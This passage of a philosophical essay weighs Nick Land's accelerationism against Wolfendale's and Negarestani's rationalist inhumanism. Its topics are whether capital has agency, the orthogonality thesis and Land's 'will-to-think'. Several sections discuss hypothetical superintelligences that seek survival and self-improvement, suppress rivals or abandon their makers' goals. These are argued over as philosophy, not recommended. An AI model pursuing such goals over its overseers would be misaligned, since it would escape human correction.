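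This reply succeeds against anyone who thinks that the argument about agency refutes Land's forecast, but it requires Land to give up some of his other claims. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land says of capitalism that "the process is the critique". Critique, for Kant, is reason examining its own claims and their limits. Competition can close a bakery, but it doesn't examine the bakery in this sense. If a supermarket sells bread below cost until the bakery shuts, nobody has shown that the bakery's bread was worse, or that the town is better off. If capitalism only behaves as if it had purposes, it can only behave as if it were criticizing anything. An essay on TripleAmpersand (2025) similarly criticizes Land's contempt for democracy, accusing him of "preferring verdicts that never have to justify themselves".

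Ray Brassier had already challenged Land on agency at a 2010 symposium at Goldsmiths in London, focusing on human agency. According to Xenogothic's *XG Reading Group 2.2* (2021), a blogger's notes on the talk, Land inverts Kant. Kant thought that people can't know things as they are in themselves, and Land adds that people can't know the thing that produces their thoughts, which is capital. On this theory, capital carries out the critique, and human ideas about the world are a by-product. It is then hard to see who could accelerate anything, and Xenogothic compares people to a car that something else is driving.

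Brassier put the difficulty as a question: "under what conditions could you will the impossibility of willing?" Anyone who urges others to give in to capital is asking them to make a decision, but according to Land's theory their decisions have no effect. Land's more recent advice, that people can't command the process but can move with it, has the same problem, because a person could decide not to move with it. The paradox doesn't affect his forecast, since a doctor can predict a death without recommending it. Brassier later wrote the preface to Wolfendale's book, and Wolfendale's theory of autonomy provides an account of willing, which the objection needs.

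### Power without purposes

Capital may be very powerful and hard to control even if it has no purposes of its own. Its lack of autonomy could make it worse to deal with, because a market can't be persuaded the way a dictator, in principle, can.

A fixed end makes capital's response easier to predict, which helps anyone trying to steer it. When the British government announced a tax on sugary drinks, to start in 2018, many manufacturers cut the sugar before the tax took effect. The government got less sugar in drinks even though the manufacturers were still pursuing profit. It is much less clear that this would work for AI, because a country that slows its own companies may lose to a rival. Anarchai's *nihilism prometheism capitalism* (2018) says the split between left and unconditional accelerationists is over whether anyone can manage these forces, a question that a theory of agency can't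 settle.

Capital can also wear down people's autonomy without having any itself. Wolfendale complains that economists treat choice as effortless, when it uses up attention. People who have to make too many trivial choices have less attention left for the question of how they want to live. His target is neoliberal philosophy, and the complaint doesn't depend on anyone having intended the result. Choosing among forty electricity tariffs, for example, can take up a person's evening whether or not an inhuman intelligence is behind them.

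Treating capital as an agent changes who has to answer for its effects. A critical essay in Epoch Magazine warns that once people imagine capitalism as an inhuman intelligence "selecting for its own future", dispossession starts to look like a necessary effect of a larger process. In the Aeon essay, Wolfendale describes a related danger, that of institutions handing decisions to AI systems that make mistakes but can't take responsibility for them. If his account of agency is right, the market can't take responsibility either. But when a bank evicts a family, the family can ask the people who wrote the lending rules and signed the order why they did so.

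## Whether greater intelligence sets its own ends

Even if the market is not an agent, it may one day produce machines that are, and a good deal would then depend on their goals. Many people who worry about advanced AI accept the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to something else. The standard example is a machine that is far more intelligent than any human and whose only final goal is to make paperclips.

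The thesis resembles David Hume's view that reason and morality are independent, but it is more modest. *General purpose intelligence*, a paper defending the thesis, uses "intelligence" to mean only efficiency, the ability to solve problems with limited knowledge and resources. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* explains what would refute the thesis by comparing a superintelligence that wants paperclips for their own sake with one that makes them because someone pays it to. If the thesis is right, the first can be as good at making paperclips as the second. The thesis would be false if the first could keep wanting paperclips only because a defect kept it from noticing how pointless they are, since that defect would also make it a worse thinker.

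### Land's will-to-think

Land rejects the thesis. Omohundro expects almost any AI to seek certain things, such as survival and better thinking, which most people regard as instrumental goals. Land claims on his blog that these are the only final goals that matter, because nature has never produced a final value except by exaggerating an instrumental one. For example, people enjoy sugar for its own sake because sweet fruit gave their ancestors energy.

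He also argues that self-improving intelligence will outcompete intelligence that serves some outside goal. If one machine works on its own intelligence and another works on making paperclips, the first will pull ahead and eventually take whatever the second needs.

Land's most interesting argument adapts a thought experiment from writing on AI, in which Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he can foresee the murders, and an AI would supposedly protect its goals for the same reason. Land's version of the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent, but it might also change his values in ways he couldn't work out without taking it. The will-to-think is the desire to take this pill. Land says that anyone who refuses is putting some other value above thinking, and can't defend that choice without thinking, which already concedes that thought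 is the final authority.

This argument proves less than Land wants it to. Gandhi can think hard with the mind he has and decide to keep it. Using intelligence to reach a decision doesn't commit him to wanting more of it, just as using existing roads doesn't commit a campaigner to supporting a new motorway.

### Useful for almost anything

The main objection to Land is that intelligence can be useful for nearly every goal without being a goal in itself. Suppose a machine has ten years to make as many paperclips as possible and can make a million a year. It can instead spend any year improving itself, which doubles its rate but produces no paperclips that year. If it never improves itself, it will make 10 million. If it spends the first eight years on improvement, it will then make 256 million a year and finish with 512 million, the most it can achieve. For those eight years it behaves exactly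 like a machine whose goal is intelligence itself. The difference shows only afterward, when it starts making paperclips while the other machine keeps improving itself.

Land calls a superintelligence Pythia, after the priestess of the oracle at Delphi. He sums up his case by saying that if everything we want leads through her, then "what we really want is Pythia". In *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), published by Triple Ampersand, Reza Negarestani replies that he needs oxygen to write, but it doesn't follow that what he really wants is oxygen.

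In the Aeon essay, Wolfendale objects to an assumption that Land shares with many of his opponents, that to act is to maximise some quantity. People's preferences are incomplete and keep changing, he says, and most of what they do doesn't optimise anything. He thinks the pursuit of power looks inevitable only under this assumption. Someone who wants to cook a good dinner doesn't first spend eight years on chemistry. He also doubts that self-improvement leads to an explosion of intelligence, since humans already improve themselves and "we clearly aren't gods". This point is weaker, because people can't copy their minds or redesign their brains, while a computer program might be able to copy and redesign itself.

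### Whether competition closes the gap

A more careful version of Land's argument appeared in 2026. On this version, a paperclip machine is possible and a superintelligence need not be kind, but the paperclip machine would lose to a rival whose only goal is to become more capable. As its understanding of physics changes, the paperclip machine has to keep working out which arrangements of matter count as paperclips. The rival avoids this work, and over a long enough contest even a small saving of effort could be decisive.

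The rival has a similar problem, though. It has to keep working out what counts as intelligence, which people have found much harder to define than a paperclip.

Critics of the argument also pointed out that thinking uses energy, so competition removes intelligence that isn't worth the energy it uses. A young sea squirt swims with a simple brain, then settles on a rock and breaks most of that brain down. The critics imagined the same thing on a cosmic scale, with swarms of machines just clever enough to copy themselves and consume everything within reach. Land's defenders replied that intelligence also brings in resources. Human brains use a lot of energy, but humans control far more of the Earth than any other animal does, and an army combining clever and simple machines might beat the swarm.

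Both sides have good examples, and the examples are compatible. Competition favours as much intelligence as is useful in a given environment, which is sometimes a lot and sometimes none. Bacteria have survived without brains for more than three billion years. Ever more intelligence could still remain useful in the future, but Land needs a reason to expect this.

Competition might also stop. A machine with a trivial goal, such as making paperclips, could get far enough ahead to suppress every rival, and then no competitor could punish it for keeping that goal. Land's side replied that the machine would need enormous intelligence to stay in charge, since it would have to watch for threats it had never seen before. That may be true, but needing intelligence to protect its goal doesn't make the machine value intelligence above that goal.

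The best evidence for Land's defenders is human history. Evolution gave people drives for food, sex and status, and these somehow led to category theory, polar expeditions and a devotion to chess that has ruined some people's lives. This is a good reason to doubt that a very intelligent being would keep a petty goal unchanged. It doesn't support the will-to-think, because people have come to want many different things, including life in a monastery, rather than all wanting greater intelligence. That variety is closer to what Wolfendale would expect.

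### From giving reasons to promoting freedom

Wolfendale can accept the orthogonality thesis if intelligence means efficiency, since he thinks many systems solve problems they haven't chosen. His argument about ends starts from reasoning, which he understands as Robert Brandom does. For Brandom, reasoning is a social practice of giving and asking for reasons, and the meaning of a sentence depends on its role in this practice. An engineer who declares a bridge safe, for example, commits herself to accepting that a loaded lorry can cross it. If someone shows her a crack, she has to explain why it doesn't matter or withdraw her claim.

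Wolfendale told Rorotoko that norms "are not metaphysically mysterious", and *The Reformatting of Homo Sapiens* sketches how these rules could have arisen without a supernatural source. Early humans divided practical tasks into steps that they could copy, improve and teach. They used words to coordinate these tasks, and later developed statements that could serve as reasons for other statements.

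Language then let people get beyond the problems evolution had prepared them for. Wolfendale's example is weight. People have an inborn feel for how heavy things are, but it works only in the Earth's gravity. The concept of mass gets its meaning from its relations to force and acceleration, so someone who understands it can calculate how a hammer will behave on the Moon. Any fact may turn out to be relevant to a question. As Newson explains the view, there is also no final belief or goal at which the questioning has to stop.

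That leaves open what anyone should want. Newson quotes Wolfendale's answer from the essay "Why Does Anything Matter?" Wolfendale writes that the only thing that matters necessarily is that "something must matter". He concludes that whoever we are and whatever we want, we should care about our own freedom and other people's, and promote its "unconstrained evolution". His reasoning is probably that any particular goal may turn out to be a mistake, so everyone needs the freedom to discover and correct the mistake.

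This reasoning extends less obviously to other people's freedom. In the Aeon essay, Wolfendale takes from Hegel the idea that free people need ways to hold one another accountable, and he writes that freedom "has always been best preserved by gifting it to others." A king whose courtiers are too frightened to contradict him has lost his best means of finding out that he is wrong. That gives him a good reason to free them, but not yet a reason to free the miners, whose opinions he never asked for. Wolfendale could add Kant's principle that a reason has to hold for everyone, but his conclusion would then depend mostly on that principle.

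### Two kinds of inhumanism

Wolfendale and Land both think intelligence can outgrow human beings. Wolfendale calls his version rationalist inhumanism and describes it as separating rationality from the animal that happens to have it. He thinks reason turned human bodies into responsible subjects and could do the same for very different bodies. *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part I* (Negarestani, 2014) had presented inhumanism as a continuation of Enlightenment humanism, a wave that erases "the self-portrait of man drawn in sand" so that people can revise what being human means.

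Land thinks selection carries intelligence beyond the human, while Wolfendale and Negarestani think justification does. If a company built a mind that disagreed with us about how to run a city, Land would let the contest between us decide. Wolfendale would expect the mind to explain itself, and us to change our plans if its reasons were better. He hopes for artificial persons whom people treat as equals, "Children by any other name." Negarestani adds that any being that can make judgements and answer for them could acquire the status of a human, and that it would then be wrong to treat it as a tool.

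Land imagines a superintelligence freeing itself by abandoning its makers' goals and improving its own mind. On Wolfendale's account of autonomy, it would only have exchanged one fixed goal for another. If it could never ask whether more intelligence was worth having, it would be less free than a person who could.

### Negarestani's attack on Land

Negarestani's central point in his 2025 essay is that winning a competition doesn't justify anything. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini between a trait that survivors have and a trait that selection favoured. Every surviving mammal has a heart that pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its ancestors survived because of the pumping. Similarly, if the most intelligent machines prevail, it may be because their owners had the most electricity.

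He then accuses Land of exempting himself from criticism. When Land treats an objection as a symptom of human panic, he no longer has to answer it. Negarestani says a view counts as philosophy only if others can make its holders answer objections and revise it, and he calls Land's work "anti-philosophy" because it fails this test.

This definition of philosophy assumes the authority of reason, which a skeptic about reason would dispute. A thinker who won't answer objections may have left philosophy, but he could still be right, and Land may not mind leaving. Negarestani himself cites a memoir in which Land pursues "experiments in the unknown" even if it means repudiating philosophy.

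The accusation has more force when Land argues. He defends the will-to-think on the grounds that nobody can overrule thought without thinking. If so, he can't dismiss other people's thoughts as symptoms while treating his own as insights. A sceptic could reply that using reasons against reason is consistent. Sextus Empiricus, an ancient sceptic, compared his arguments to a laxative, which leaves the body along with everything else. But this defence isn't open to Land, because it requires the sceptic to give up all doctrine and Land holds an extensive one.

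Land could also stop arguing and wait for events to prove him right. Lê's *Spirit in the Crypt* (2019), a review of Negarestani's book *Intelligence and Spirit*, takes Land's side in roughly this way. As Negarestani reports it, Lê treats the neorationalists as dogmatic humanists and trusts superior intelligences to correct our illusions better than discussion can. This is partly right, since a collapsed bridge can settle a dispute that engineers have argued over for years. But engineers still have to work out whether the design, the steel or an overloaded lorry was to blame, and they do that by giving reasons. This reply starts from the kind of test that Land prefers, so it doesn't beg the question.

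### Newson's objections to Wolfendale

Newson thinks Wolfendale has brought back the final goal he wanted to do without. In his account, free beings can revise any goal but may not give up freedom, so their final goal is to go on revising their goals. She says this merely renames what older philosophers called "the good". Wolfendale himself finds his position "surprisingly similar to utilitarianism".

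Wolfendale could answer that freedom is a condition of having goals rather than one more goal, just as a debating society's rule that anyone may speak is different from the motions it passes. This answer would work if people only had to respect freedom, but he wants them to promote it. They then have to ask, as a utilitarian would, whether they may imprison one innocent person to free five others. Neither the Aeon essay nor *The Reformatting of Homo Sapiens* answers that question.

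Negarestani's remark about oxygen is also a problem for Wolfendale. He argues that we need freedom to pursue anything properly and so should promote it, much as Land argues that we need intelligence to get anything we want and so should want intelligence. Wolfendale can reply that oxygen is a means to writing, while freedom is part of what choosing a goal consists in. That difference is real, and it shows that someone who gives up freedom stops choosing, but we still need a reason why nobody should ever choose to give it up.

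Newson also doubts that we can use freedom to decide which technologies to support. She says most people who favour access to hormones and surgery do so because these relieve distress and advance equality, not simply because we are free to use them. She contrasts these with Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, which let users generate pornographic images of real people. Wolfendale can answer that case because such images take away a woman's control over how she appears to others. He would find it harder to explain why a dying patient with no more choices to make should have morphine.

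Newson's complaint about the sharp line between rational and other beings becomes more serious once there is a duty to promote freedom, because the line then helps determine who benefits from that duty. If language marks the line, newborn babies don't count as rational beings. Wolfendale is confident enough in the line to argue against vegetarianism. Newson asks why someone who rejects prejudice against silicon should keep it against animals.

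*The Reformatting of Homo Sapiens* gives him a partial answer by describing how small steps led to a large difference. Number systems developed in a similar way. Tally marks and Roman numerals become unmanageable for large numbers, but ten digits and a rule about their position can express any whole number. Wolfendale can say that language made human thought general in the same way, and that a crow's thought never became general. This supports a sharp distinction between a crow and an adult human, but it doesn't explain what we owe to a baby, who can't reason yet, or to a dog, who never will. He doesn't discuss either case in that paper or in the Aeon essay.

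Newson's last objection is political. Wolfendale supports his socialism by saying that people's ability to understand and change themselves depends "to some extent" on their ability to do so collectively. She replies that a right-accelerationist, who wants to free markets and technology from political control, could treat this dependence on others as one more natural obstacle to remove.

Wolfendale's best reply comes from his own account of reason. In the April 2026 part of the Rorotoko interview, he says that liberals mistake freedom for the absence of interference and overlook the conditions that make choice possible. If reasoning is something people do together, other people are among those conditions. A chess player who gets rid of every possible opponent can no longer play the game, so he hasn't overcome one of its limitations.

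That argument answers someone who wants to depend on nobody, but few right-accelerationists want that. Five hundred rich investors could move to a private island, criticise one another's plans and buy machines to do the work. They would have one another to reason with and would need nobody else. To object, Wolfendale would have to show that they should promote the freedom of people they never meet. So far he has given them no better reason than the king had to free his miners.
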